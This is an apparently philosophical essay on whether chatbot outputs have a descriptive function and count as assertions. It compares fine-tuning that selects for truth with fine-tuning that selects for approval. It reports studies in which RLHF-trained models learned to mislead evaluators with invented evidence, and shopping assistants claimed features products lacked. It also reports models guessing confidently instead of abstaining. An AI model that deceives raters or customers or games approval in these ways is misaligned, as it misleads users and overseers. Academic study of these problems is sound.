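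A fine-tuned model does still produce text by picking likely next pieces. Methods that train on people's preferences also usually keep the model close to its original behaviour so that its writing stays fluent. In a standard version of this method, if training runs to its optimum, each answer ends up with a probability proportional to

(original probability) × e^(r/β),

where r is the reward for the answer and β is the strength of the pull towards the original model. With a reward of 1 for "Canberra" and 0 for "Sydney", original probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, and a β of 1, the probability of "Canberra" rises only to about 0.64. The fine-tuned model is still largely a model of the forum. With a β of 0.2, the probability of "Canberra" rises to about 0.99.

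In both cases, though, the reward has moved the probabilities away from what people write on the forum and toward the correct answer. Shanahan's description fits the mechanism, but knowing the mechanism isn't enough to tell us the function, just as a heart has the function of pumping blood even though each of its muscle cells only contracts and relaxes.

Coelho Mollo and Millière make a similar point by distinguishing a model's proximate function from its ultimate functions. The proximate function is to predict the next piece of text, and only text determines whether the model succeeds at it. Ultimate functions are the broader tasks it performs by predicting text, such as describing a real situation accurately. A model can have both kinds of function.

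Shanahan's objection is stronger against LaMDA than against Sparrow. LaMDA learned to correct its drafts by predicting what crowdworkers had written. If a crowdworker made a mistake in a correction, LaMDA's error was lower when it reproduced the mistake. A pre-trained model learns "Sydney" from a forum in the same way. One could therefore say that LaMDA learned to continue text as a fact-checker would, and that a false sentence is not a failure if a fact-checker might well have written it.

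The best reply is that selection also took place outside the network. The developers had crowdworkers produce those corrections because they wanted text that agreed with reliable sources, and they would not have wanted corrections that made the drafts less accurate. The truth of the corrections therefore helps explain why LaMDA has the weights it has, even though the training program never compared a sentence with the world. LaMDA's predictions of which rewrites people would judge correct also helped rank its candidate replies.

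How much this reply achieves depends on whether the developers' choice of training text counts as part of the selection. If it does, the compilers of an encyclopaedia could give a descriptive function to a model that learned only to predict the encyclopaedia's text, without any fine-tuning. The important question would then be whether somebody chose a model's training text for its truth, not whether the model was fine-tuned. Sparrow's case is simpler, because reinforcement learning scored Sparrow's own answers and had no existing text for them to match.

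### How internal states could come to represent the world

The argument so far depends on the assumption that a model's words are about Canberra. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave a well-known reason to doubt this. They imagined an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands, learns the statistical patterns in two castaways' messages, and begins to answer them. It has no experience of what the castaways' words refer to, so its replies seem to get any meaning they have from the castaways who read them. A language model trained only on text seems to be in much the same position.

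Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model's internal states and outputs can be about the world independently of how people interpret them. The published version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), gives two conditions for this. The internal states must be causally connected to things in the world in a way that makes them carry information about those things, and a history of selection must have given the states the function of carrying that information.

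Coelho Mollo and Millière think the causal condition is fairly easy to meet. People who live in a world with coconuts and capital cities write about them, so the world affects what they write. A model that learns from their text is therefore indirectly connected to coconuts. Most people are connected to enriched uranium only through what they have heard or read, yet their thoughts and statements are still about uranium. On this argument, a language model extends the same kind of causal connection by one more step.

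The condition about selection is harder to meet, because many things carry information without having the function of doing so, as smoke does about fire. Coelho Mollo and Millière first argue that fine-tuning can supply the function. Raters favour factually accurate outputs, and training strengthens the internal states that make such outputs more likely. For example, a pattern of activity in the network might tend to occur when the question is about a country's capital and lead to the name of the right city. Training would preserve this pattern because it carries information about capitals and so helps to produce accurate answers. In a later post about the paper, they call this their most straightforward argument that a model can meet the condition.

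A chatbot that often hallucinates can still have internal states whose function is to carry information about the world. Prey animals, similarly, often react to a predator that isn't there, because a false alarm harms them much less than a missed predator, yet their internal states still have the function of detecting predators. So LaMDA's groundedness of 73 per cent is no evidence that its outputs lack a descriptive function.

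The argument supports Butlin and Viebahn's cautious claim about fine-tuned models, but its conclusion is about internal states and meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière say they don't address whether language models perform linguistic acts. They also use a broader notion than descriptive function. They suggest that training for helpfulness or harmlessness can give a model functions that involve the world, because whether an answer helps somebody depends on more than language. That may be so, but a function can involve the world without being descriptive. A lullaby's function is to get a baby to sleep, and it doesn't describe anything. A comforting falsehood might even count as a helpful answer, because only training for accuracy makes falsity itself a failure.

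### Can pre-training be enough?

Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that predicting text can sometimes give internal states the same kind of function without any fine-tuning. People can report one situation in a vast number of ways. A network would need far more capacity to memorise all these reports separately than to keep track of the situation and work out what people would write about it. Training for prediction therefore favours internal states that track the situation, at least where the text depends on it in a regular way.

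Their main example is Othello-GPT, a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to predict moves in written records of the board game Othello. Nobody gave the network the rules or showed it a board. Memorising whole games would have been impractical, because if players always had five legal moves to choose from, they could play the first 20 moves in about 95 trillion ways. But the legal moves depend only on whose turn it is and where the pieces are, so keeping track of the board makes prediction much easier.

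Neel Nanda and colleagues found that the network did keep track of the board. They identified patterns in its internal activity that correspond to each square being empty, holding a piece of the player whose turn it is, or holding an opponent's piece. When they altered the activity to represent an opponent's piece as the player's own, the network's predictions changed to moves that would be legal on the altered board. The internal record therefore influences the network's predictions, and Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that its function is to carry information about the state of the game.

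They do not claim that this happens with every topic. Othello has explicit rules for which moves are legal, whereas most writing about politics or medicine follows no such rules. But if the argument is right for even some topics, it is wrong to say simply that pre-trained models only predict text while fine-tuned models represent the world.

This is compatible with Butlin and Viebahn's requirement, because the requirement concerns outputs. Suppose one of Othello-GPT's training records contained an illegal move. Even if the network's internal record of the board were perfectly accurate at that point, it would have a lower error if it predicted the illegal move. Similarly, a pre-trained model might contain accurate information about Australia and about the sort of person who wrote a particular forum post. If that person thinks the capital is Sydney, the model would use both kinds of information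 well by continuing with "Sydney". A good impressionist may also use extensive knowledge of the world to produce a false sentence that sounds exactly like a certain politician. The sentence is meaningful and about real things, but its being false doesn't make the impression worse.

A prompt might also give a pre-trained model a new standard for its outputs. In an experiment by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick, the language model GPT-3 received examples that matched names of colours with the numerical codes that computers use for them, then supplied codes for other colours. It did well without special training for the task. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that such examples can set a task whose success depends on the world, so that a wrong code is an error. But if the examples had contained a consistent mistake, such as swapping red and blue in every code, the most likely continuation would presumably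 have repeated it. The standard that the prompt sets is to continue the pattern, which requires correct codes only when the examples are correct.

### Whether the connection to the world belongs only to the raters

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that what matters is a direct relation between representations and things in the world, but he denies that training provides it. In his view, training selects outputs for being adequate as language, and any connection with the world comes from the people who rate them. When a rater prefers "Canberra" to "Sydney", the rater knows something about Australia, but the network learns only which string of letters the rater prefers.

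Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on Coelho Mollo and Millière's post, raised a related worry. Engineers also tune ordinary industrial controllers, such as those that regulate heating, until humans judge that they behave successfully, and he asked how fine-tuning a model is supposed to differ.

People come between the network and the world, but this does not seem decisive. Suppose a factory worker adjusts each new thermometer until it agrees with one she already trusts. She supplies the standard, but a thermometer she has adjusted still fails if it reads 15 degrees in a 25-degree room. Butlin and Viebahn can also accept that simple devices such as Kryszak's controllers have functions. A controller's signal to a boiler has the function of changing the temperature, which makes it more like an order than a description, but the controller's temperature reading may well have a descriptive function.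 This is not a problem for the requirement that an output have a descriptive function, since a talking clock also meets it.

Cojocariu's objection is stronger when raters judge only how an answer reads. The adjusted thermometer responds to the heat in the room, but a chatbot trained to sound right to people who don't check anything may respond to little except style. The objection is weaker when raters look things up, as LaMDA's did. Some newer training for programming uses no raters. The training program runs the model's code and bases the reward on whether the code passes its tests. A person wrote the tests, but code that fails them gets no reward, however convincing it looks to a reader.

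### Which of several effects training selects for

Even if raters can provide a connection to the world, it is still unclear what their ratings select for. A true answer often also agrees with the search results, seems plausible, and pleases the rater. Training reinforces answers that have all of these properties, so it isn't obvious whether the output's function is to be true or to have one of the other properties.

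The same problem arises with animals. A frog flicks its tongue at small dark things that move past it, and in its natural surroundings most of these are flies. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether the function of the frog's visual system is to detect flies, food, or small dark moving things. Millikan emphasises how the frog benefits, which favours food, while Karen Neander emphasises what the visual system responds to, which favours small dark moving things. If the frog snaps at a lead pellet thrown past it, its visual system has made a mistake on Millikan's view but not on Neander's.

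Elliott Sober's distinction between selection *of* something and selection *for* it helps with some cases. He describes a toy that contains balls of different sizes separated by layers with holes. When the toy is shaken, only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and all the smallest balls are green. There is selection *of* green balls but selection *for* small ones, because their size gets them through the holes. To find out which property matters, one can consider balls that have only one of the two. A large green ball would stay at the top, and a small red one would fall.

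The same test applies to language models. Pre-training selects for matching the text. A model that predicts a printed multiplication table gets the arithmetic right because the table is nearly always right, but if the table has a misprint, the model has a lower error when it predicts the misprint. In fine-tuning, the important cases are true answers that look wrong and false answers that look right. If raters recognize these cases often enough to reward the true answers, fine-tuning selects for truth. If they reward whatever looks right, true answers are selected only because they happen to look right, like the green balls.

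Training can select for more than approval, even though the reward depends directly on the rating. Natural selection also depends directly on survival and reproduction, but hearts still have the function of pumping because pumping is how they contribute to survival. Similarly, answers could win approval by being true, as they would if raters checked them against good sources and preferred the ones that passed. Truth would then be part of what training selected for, even though it affected the weights only through people's judgements.

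Coelho Mollo and Millière regard general worries about the exact content of representations as misguided, because theories of representation are meant to explain how systems work. If the frog survives either way, a biologist may not need to decide whether it represents flies or food. The choice matters more for a chatbot, because each possible function makes different answers count as failures. Suppose a Sparrow-like model finds a page with an outdated population figure for Canberra and repeats it. The model has failed if the function of its answers is to be true, but it has succeeded if their function is to agree with the evidence it found. In the second case, its false answer is no more a failure than "Sydney" was for the pre-trained model.

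## Whether the training selects for truth or for approval

Fine-tuning may select for true answers, answers that agree with a source, or answers that just seem right, depending on what the developers reward. A small calculation shows how much difference the reward can make.

### One question with two rewards

In an imaginary example, a pre-trained model answers a question about Australia's capital with "Sydney" 50 per cent of the time, "Canberra" 40 per cent of the time and some other city 10 per cent of the time. Developers fine-tune it with the method described earlier, which keeps the model close to its original behaviour. The method maximises

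(average reward) − β × (average of ln(new probability / original probability)).

The second term penalizes moving away from the original model. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total, so r − β ln(new probability / original probability), where r is an answer's reward, must be the same for every answer. Each answer's new probability is therefore proportional to (original probability) × e^(r/β), which is the formula from before.

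Let β be 0.5. If the true answer gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, "Canberra" has a weight of 0.4 × e², or about 2.96, while "Sydney" keeps its weight of 0.5 and the other cities together keep theirs of 0.1. The probability of "Canberra" is then 2.96 / 3.56, or about 0.83.

Now suppose the reward is the share of raters who approve an answer. If 60 per cent approve "Sydney", 40 per cent approve "Canberra" and nobody approves anything else, the weights become 0.5 × e^1.2 for "Sydney" and 0.4 × e^0.8 for "Canberra".

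| Answer | Original probability | After rewarding truth | After rewarding approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Canberra | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.34 |
| Another city | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Rewarding approval makes the true answer less likely than it was before fine-tuning, even though two-fifths of the raters approve it.

The training favours "Canberra" instead if more than one rater in six looks the answer up and approves only "Canberra", while the rest divide as before. At exactly one in six, the two answers receive the same reward. If half the raters look it up, "Canberra" receives a reward of 0.7 and "Sydney" 0.3, and the probability of "Canberra" rises to about 0.62.

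Training on thousands of questions strengthens general ways of producing answers, so one question isn't enough to determine the function of a model's answers. When asked for a country's capital, a model might name the actual capital or the city that people think is the capital. Both methods produce "Paris" for France, and they differ only for countries like Australia, whose capital many people wrongly think is Sydney. If most raters know most capitals, truth helps explain why they approved the answers they did. But a model that can also learn where raters go wrong will get more approval by repeating their mistakes. How much this happens in practice is an empirical question.

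### When wrong answers become more convincing

To study this question, researchers need tasks on which they can measure truth and approval separately. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used two such tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). In one, a model with 7 billion weights read a question about a long passage, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The reward came from a reward model, which the researchers trained in two versions, one on people's evaluations of such arguments and the other on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' replies.

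In the other task, a model of similar size wrote computer programs. A pilot study had shown that people usually check a program with two or three simple tests. The researchers imitated this by giving a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. Problems had an average of 34 tests.

People then judged outputs from before and after the training without knowing which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each answer and could consult the passage. Ten students had ten minutes for each program and could run tests of their own. The last two columns of the table show how often they accepted a wrong output as correct on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

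| Task and source of the reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, evaluations of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs hardly changed in any of the three cases. After training, the model's arguments for wrong answers contained more convincing invented evidence and were more consistent, whereas before training the model might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other. The programs became harder to read, and one wrong program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the full set of tests.

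When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, more outputs were correct, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the reading questions, the model's arguments were often so unconvincing that people said they were unsure. The other reward had made outputs more convincing but not more often correct, so the two results together are a real case of the separation that Elliott Sober's toy illustrates with coloured balls.

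The second experiment also shows how narrow a function can be. The reward depended only on which answer the model chose, not on its argument. So a wrong choice was a failure by the standard of the training, but a false sentence in the argument was a failure only if it led the model to choose wrongly.

These were small models by today's standards, and the evaluators had little time. But lack of time probably wasn't the whole explanation, because the people whose evaluations trained the first reward model had no time limit. Sparrow's raters also had an easier job, since they compared a reply with a short passage from the web. The experiment shows that training on human feedback can select for being convincing, but not that it always does.

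### Training for satisfied customers

Some developers may not ask raters whether an answer is correct. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested models trained for immediate user satisfaction. The models acted as shopping assistants for customers who could see only the prices of three products. The customer wanted a certain feature, such as 5G support, and the researchers controlled what the assistant knew about whether the cheapest product had it. They compared 3,600 scenarios before and after the training. The table shows how often Meta's Llama-3-8b claimed that the product had the feature.

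| What the model's information said | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The model might have made these claims because training had damaged its grasp of the product information. To check, Liang and colleagues compared its claims with the answers it favoured in a multiple-choice test. They call the result the Bullshit Index:

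BI = 1 − |r|,

where r is the correlation between the probability that the model gives to a statement in the multiple-choice test and whether it then claims that the statement is true. For example, suppose it gives two statements a probability of 0.9 and two others 0.1. If it affirms the first pair and denies the second, r is 1 and the index is 0. If it affirms one statement from each pair, r is 0 and the index is 1. A model that affirmed exactly the statements it rated improbable would have an r of −1, so its index would also be 0. Like a liar's claims, its claims would depend on what it rated probable, but in reverse.

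The index rose by about 0.29 after training. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth, more than it had become confused about it. The index measures how closely two kinds of output are related, so it doesn't depend on the separate question of whether a probability in a multiple-choice test amounts to a belief.

This is a very clear case of selection for approval. If the trained model tells a customer that a phone supports 5G when it doesn't, the reply is of the kind that earned high ratings. It misleads the customer, but it is not an error by the standard of this training.

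The model still claimed the feature more often when the product had it. This sensitivity to the facts may be left over from earlier training. Biologists say that a trait can lose its function when selection no longer maintains it, as happened with the eyes of some cave fish. Later training may similarly gradually remove a descriptive function that earlier training supplied.

The experiment also shows that a sentence can serve a descriptive function without being honest. After training, the model more often produced true but misleading statements, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. Liang and colleagues estimate that the harm each such reply did to customers' decisions nearly doubled. A sentence about past returns has not failed as a description if the returns really were high. Training that rewarded only true sentences would therefore not prevent such replies.

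### Rewards for guessing

Developers can avoid the weaknesses of raters by automatically comparing a model's answer with a reference answer. If the reference answer is "Canberra", the answer "Sydney" will not match, however persuasively the model argues for it. But a model can still do well under this reward by guessing.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They trace such errors first to pre-training. Nobody can work out one person's birthday from other people's, so a model can know it only if the training text contains it, preferably more than once. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70 per cent of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.7 are right. In a simplified mathematical setting,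 they prove that a well-calibrated pre-trained model's error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20 per cent of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent of them wrong. National capitals appear often, so real models seldom get them wrong, and the example of Sydney is useful mainly because it is simple.

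Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that standard tests discourage this, because they give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave partial credit at most. Developers use such scores to choose training data and methods, and to decide which models to release. These choices may therefore favour guessing even when the reward during training doesn't.

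Scoring that gives a point for a right birthday and nothing for a wrong one still selects for truth, since a wrong answer is a failure, but it doesn't discourage guessing. A student who doesn't know when a battle took place and writes "1415" in an exam is trying to give the right date and loses nothing by guessing. Timothy Williamson's rule allows people to assert only what they know, so the student's answer would be improper if it were an assertion. Right-or-wrong scoring can therefore supply a descriptive function without selecting for answers that meet this stricter norm. Scoring that makes a false answer worse than no answer comes closer to selecting for them.

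Models released in 2025 still guessed often. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) discuss two OpenAI models in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of their argument published in *Nature*. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained much more often and made far fewer errors. But o4-mini had slightly more right answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have preferred it.

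The researchers also tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. This check reduced errors in all four models, but it also reduced the number of right answers, so it looked harmful by the usual measure. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the question and scored the models by it, the check improved the results at every penalty they tried.

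The models abstained more when the stated penalty for an error was higher, but not enough. Without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of three and nine points, so they would have done better to abstain every time. Fewer than 75 per cent of the answers they gave were right at the three-point penalty, and fewer than 90 per cent at the nine-point penalty.

GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, apparently shows the same pattern. The website Live in the Future reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis measured the model's accuracy at 57 per cent on a test of factual knowledge, a record at the time, and its hallucination rate at nearly nine in ten. The hallucination rate is how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining, counting only the questions it didn't answer correctly. If the figures are right, GPT-5.5 answered somewhat under 40 per cent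 of all the questions wrongly and abstained on only about 5 per cent.

The website calls such results structurally inevitable, but Kalai and colleagues' argument doesn't imply this. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a blog post about their work, says that hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) supports this view with experiments on different rewards. It reports that a moderate reward for saying "I don't know" can significantly reduce wrong answers without making performance much worse, particularly in larger models. How much a model guesses therefore depends at least partly on how developers score abstaining.

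### Confident wording and high probabilities

A reply also expresses a degree of confidence. "The capital is certainly Canberra" and "I think it may be Canberra" name the same city, and a program that checks only the city will reward them equally. Training can therefore select for the right answer without selecting for the right degree of confidence.

*Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh et al., 2024) measured how closely the assertiveness of GPT-4's explanations matched its certainty. GPT-4 judged whether political statements were true, explained its verdicts and scored its own uncertainty. The researchers adjusted the uncertainty scores to fit its record of right and wrong verdicts, and used another model, trained on human ratings, to score how assertive each explanation sounded. The correlation between certainty and assertiveness was only 0.3, where 1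 would mean that a more certain verdict always came with a more assertive explanation. When GPT-4's certainty was low, its explanations tended to sound more assertive than that certainty justified.

In a survey of 467 Americans, the correlation between the model's certainty and how assertive people found the explanations was lower still, at 0.145. But the researchers had a model rewrite some of these explanations to be more or less assertive, which would weaken the correlation in any case, so the figure of 0.3 is better evidence. It doesn't show that fine-tuning caused the mismatch, because the researchers didn't test the version of GPT-4 that existed before fine-tuning.

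Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared models before and after fine-tuning, although they measured probabilities, not wording. They put 22,267 factual questions to five pre-trained models with 7 to 14 billion weights and to the versions their developers had tuned to follow instructions. They counted the wrong answers to which a model gave an average probability of at least 0.95 per token. These confident errors were 10 to 35 times as common in the tuned versions, rising from 50 to 1,768 in one pair.

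After tuning, confident right answers also became more common, but a high probability became a weaker sign that an answer was right. Of the answers with a probability of at least 0.95, 96 or 97 per cent were right for the pre-trained models, compared with 74 to 89 per cent for the tuned models. The chat format explains part of the difference, but the three tuned models that Huang and colleagues tested without it still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as their pre-trained counterparts.

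Some of the loss of calibration after fine-tuning would occur even with a perfect reward for truth, so the loss alone does not show that fine-tuning makes models less sensitive to truth. Suppose a model's information makes it 60 per cent likely that Australia's capital is Canberra and 40 per cent likely that it is Sydney. A well-calibrated pre-trained model gives the two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If developers then reward only right answers, the model gets the highest expected reward by answering "Canberra" every time, so training pushes the probability of that answer close to 1. The new probability reflects which answer the training favoured rather than how likely that answer is to be true.

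The tuned models also got fewer questions right, by about 8 to 11 percentage points. This is harder to explain in the same way, because always giving the likeliest answer should not reduce accuracy. However, developers tune such models for many purposes, so the loss doesn't show what fine-tuning for correctness would do. Huang and colleagues also limited how far training could push a preferred answer ahead of its rival, which reduced confident errors in one model by up to 35 per cent compared with the standard method.

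### The dispute over "bullshit"

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word "bullshit" for speech that is indifferent to truth. A liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, whereas a bullshitter says whatever suits his purpose, which may happen to be true. Some philosophers think that what chatbots produce is bullshit in this sense.

Wyatt, in *Output first*, reviews the debate that followed *ChatGPT is bullshit*, a 2024 paper by Hicks, Humphries and Slater. They object to the word "hallucination" for a chatbot's false answers and propose "bullshit", which they define as any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to its truth. Bullshit is hard if the speaker also intends to mislead people about what he is up to, and soft otherwise. They argue that language models produce at least soft bullshit, and also hard bullshit if we should regard the models as having that intention.

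Gunkel and Coghlan replied in 2025 that models fine-tuned for truth or correctness seem to track the truth, so calling them wholly indifferent to it is misleading. They also objected to the comparison with human bullshitters, because a person who doesn't care whether his claims are true is at least capable of caring, and whether a language model is capable of caring is very controversial. Finally, they argued that if indifference to truth is enough to make something bullshit, then everything a language model produces is bullshit, however useful.

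Wyatt illustrates the last point with two cases. In one, ChatGPT lists five articles on a philosophical topic, none of which exists. In the other, Claude comments on a draft paper and identifies real flaws that the author had missed. People would naturally call the list bullshit but not the comments.

Gunkel and Coghlan therefore recommend judging the outputs by flaws such as falsity, exaggeration and shallowness, whatever process produced them. Wyatt develops this into a definition: an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if and only if it doesn't further any of the inquiry's aims. The invented articles don't help anybody who wants to read about the topic, but the comments help the author improve the paper.

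This definition fits how people talk, but we can't use it to determine whether an output has a descriptive function. A broken thermometer's reading may not further any inquiry, yet the thermometer still has the function of showing the temperature. Conversely, a model tuned only for style may happen to give a true and useful answer, even though its training did not select for truth. We have to look at the process to identify functions, so Gunkel and Coghlan's point about tracking the truth is more relevant here than their proposal about outputs.

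Hicks, Humphries and Slater could reply that tracking the truth is different from caring about it, since a thermometer tracks the temperature without caring about anything. That is correct, but nobody would call a thermometer's readings bullshit. If "indifferent" just means "not caring", it applies to every instrument, reliable or not, and doesn't explain what is wrong with a chatbot's false answers.

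The charge of indifference is more informative if indifference comes in degrees, with a model being more indifferent the less its claims depend on its information. On this view, the shopping assistant became more indifferent when its developers trained it to satisfy customers, and training for correctness could make a model less indifferent. Wyatt allows that a better account of the process might answer Gunkel and Coghlan's objections about tracking the truth and about useful outputs. An account with degrees of indifference seems able to answer both, because it lets indifference vary between models and between outputs.

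Calling chatbots bullshitters is also a poor argument against the view that they make assertions. As Wyatt presents Frankfurt's account, a bullshitter asserts something without caring whether it is true. Anyone who calls a chatbot a bullshitter in this sense has already accepted that it asserts things. If Butlin and Viebahn are right, chatbots don't assert anything, so they can't be bullshitters in this sense.

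### Which kinds of training support a descriptive function

A kind of training supports a descriptive function if it reliably gives less reward to false answers that look right than to true answers.

Automatic checks against accurate reference answers most clearly select for truth rather than approval, because they ignore how convincing an answer sounds. They support attributing a function only to the part of the output they check, and only to the extent that they check it. A program that has to pass all 34 tests comes much closer to having the function of solving the problem than one that has to pass only the two simplest. Penalties for errors strengthen the case, since they favor silence over a false answer.

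Raters who investigate claims can have a similar effect. LaMDA's crowdworkers ran their own searches, so they had a good chance of catching a plausible falsehood. But LaMDA learned by imitating their corrections, so this case still depends on counting the developers' choice of training text as part of the selection.

Sparrow is harder to classify because its raters were shown passages from the web, which favoured answers that agreed with those passages. Such an answer arguably has the function of reporting what the source says, and it could do this well even if the source is false, just as a translation of a false statement can be accurate. But DeepMind's researchers wanted replies supported by evidence because they wanted correct replies. If their reasons for choosing the method count as part of the selection, agreement with the source is a means to truth, and the answer may have the function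 of stating the truth as well as reporting the source.

Training a chatbot to satisfy users doesn't support a descriptive function. Neither does training it on the preferences of people who don't check its answers, unless they know the subject well enough to recognise plausible errors. The same ratings may therefore select for true answers about everyday matters but merely convincing ones about medicine or law.

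Developers usually combine several kinds of training in one chatbot, so it may be too crude to ask whether its outputs in general have a descriptive function. Its answers to arithmetic problems may have one because a program checked thousands of them, while its product recommendations have none because customers rated them on the spot. Butlin and Viebahn claim only that fine-tuned models may produce outputs with descriptive functions, which is compatible with this variation. For a particular answer, their claim is only as strong as the checks developers applied to answers of that kind.

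## Understanding, belief and intention as conditions on assertion

A chatbot's sentences may have a descriptive function if its developers rewarded it for true answers. But a talking clock's announcements have one too, and the clock asserts nothing. One obvious difference between a clock and a teacher is that the teacher has a mind. Several philosophers argue that chatbots lack some part of a mind that assertion needs. Some say that chatbots mean nothing by their words, and others that they have no beliefs or intentions, cannot think about other minds, or have no respect for the people they answer.

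### Whether a chatbot's words have meanings

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a language model's sentences have no literal meaning at all. With a last step about assertion made explicit, their argument is:

1. A string of words has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whatever produced it had suitable intentions.
2. A language model has no such intentions. (Most open to doubt)
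3. So a language model's outputs have no literal meaning.
4. Nobody can assert anything with a meaningless string, so a language model asserts nothing.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with ambiguous sentences. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everybody else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, so they think she means that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false. If they are right, her intention fixed the meaning of "bat", even though her hearers had good reason to understand it differently. A speaker's intention also settles which comparison she is making with a word such as "tall". A five-year-old who is 130 centimetres tall is tall for his age but not for a human being.

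The argument also applies to words that seem unambiguous. Any sequence of marks could mean anything in some possible language, so something has to connect a speaker's words with the conventions of a particular language. "Boot" means footwear in Canada, but in Britain it can also mean the luggage space of a car. Sita's intentions help determine which kind of English she is speaking.

These intentions don't have to be conscious. On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account, Sita has one concept for the mammal and another for the equipment. Her implicit intention to talk about the mammal consists in the fact that a thought containing the first concept explains why she spoke.

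They give several reasons for denying that a language model has anything like this. Before the network receives a text, a program splits the text into tokens, which are often word fragments with no meaning of their own. The network represents "bat" by the same vector, or list of numbers, whichever kind of bat the text is about. The same type of network can learn from protein sequences or brain scans, so nothing in its design is specific to language. It also picks tokens partly at random and may give contradictory answers to the same question, whereas Sita could vary her words without changing what she was trying to say.

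The claim about vectors matters most for the ambiguous cases, but it is true only of the first step of the calculation. As the network processes a sentence, it adjusts each word's vector to take account of the other words. Mandelkern and Linzen cite research on BERT, an earlier language model, in which the adjusted vectors for an ambiguous word formed separate clusters for its different senses. A network can therefore be in one state when "bat" means the mammal and another when it means the equipment, and the difference can affect whether it goes on to mention wings or a handle. This is quite close to the structure that Hattiangadi and Schoubye find in Sita. They could reply that the network's states concern patterns of words rather than bats, but they would need a different argument to show that.

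Mandelkern and Linzen's main argument that a model's words can refer to things rests on the history of those words. Suppose Luke knows of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano only from a sentence saying that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete, when in fact Kurt Gödel proved it. If Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, even though his only belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead. His use of the name refers to Peano because the name reached him through a chain of speakers that leads back to Peano. A language model gets the name from the same chain, so its ignorance of Peano need not prevent its words from referring to him.

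In *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag replies that history alone can't determine what a word refers to. The samples of water that people have encountered contained H₂O, which may help explain why "water" refers to H₂O rather than some imaginary liquid on another planet. But those samples also contained oxygen, and "water" doesn't refer to oxygen. Adding that ordinary speakers defer to chemists doesn't solve the problem, because chemists use the word more or less strictly depending on the experiment.

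Saul Kripke, whose account of names inspired much of this debate, thought that each new speaker must intend to use a name for the same person as the speaker she learned it from. Somebody who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark has no such intention, so the aardvark's name doesn't refer to the emperor. Ostertag accepts that a model's words could refer if the model had such intentions, or if reference didn't require them, but he doubts that either is the case. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model can have an undemanding version of the intention, the sort a small child has.

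Ostertag's objection also applies to "Canberra", since the history of that name involves the city's parliament building as well as the city. How people use the name may help pick out the city, for example when they say that Canberra has suburbs. A chatbot uses the name in the same way. If patterns of use can settle what a name refers to when its history does not, a chatbot's words could refer without any intention on its part. Ostertag could still ask why a pattern in a machine's output should count as use.

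Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, gives what he considers a more direct argument that a model's words are meaningful. One component of Austin's locutionary act is the phatic act, which is uttering words as words of a particular language and in keeping with its grammar. Someone who doesn't know what the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" means can still perform a phatic act with it, if he is sensitive to its consisting of a noun and a verb. His words still mean that the dog barks. Dust that happened to settle in the shape of that sentence would contain no words, because grammar had nothing to do with how it got there. Language models are highly sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that they perform phatic acts and that their words have their ordinary meanings. He takes no position on whether the models assert anything.

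This argument doesn't fully answer Hattiangadi and Schoubye. "Bat" has two ordinary meanings in English, and we can't tell which is relevant just from knowing that a model has produced an English word, though we often can from the surrounding words and the model's internal states. So it is hard to maintain that the outputs mean nothing, even if some have less determinate meanings than Sita's sentence.

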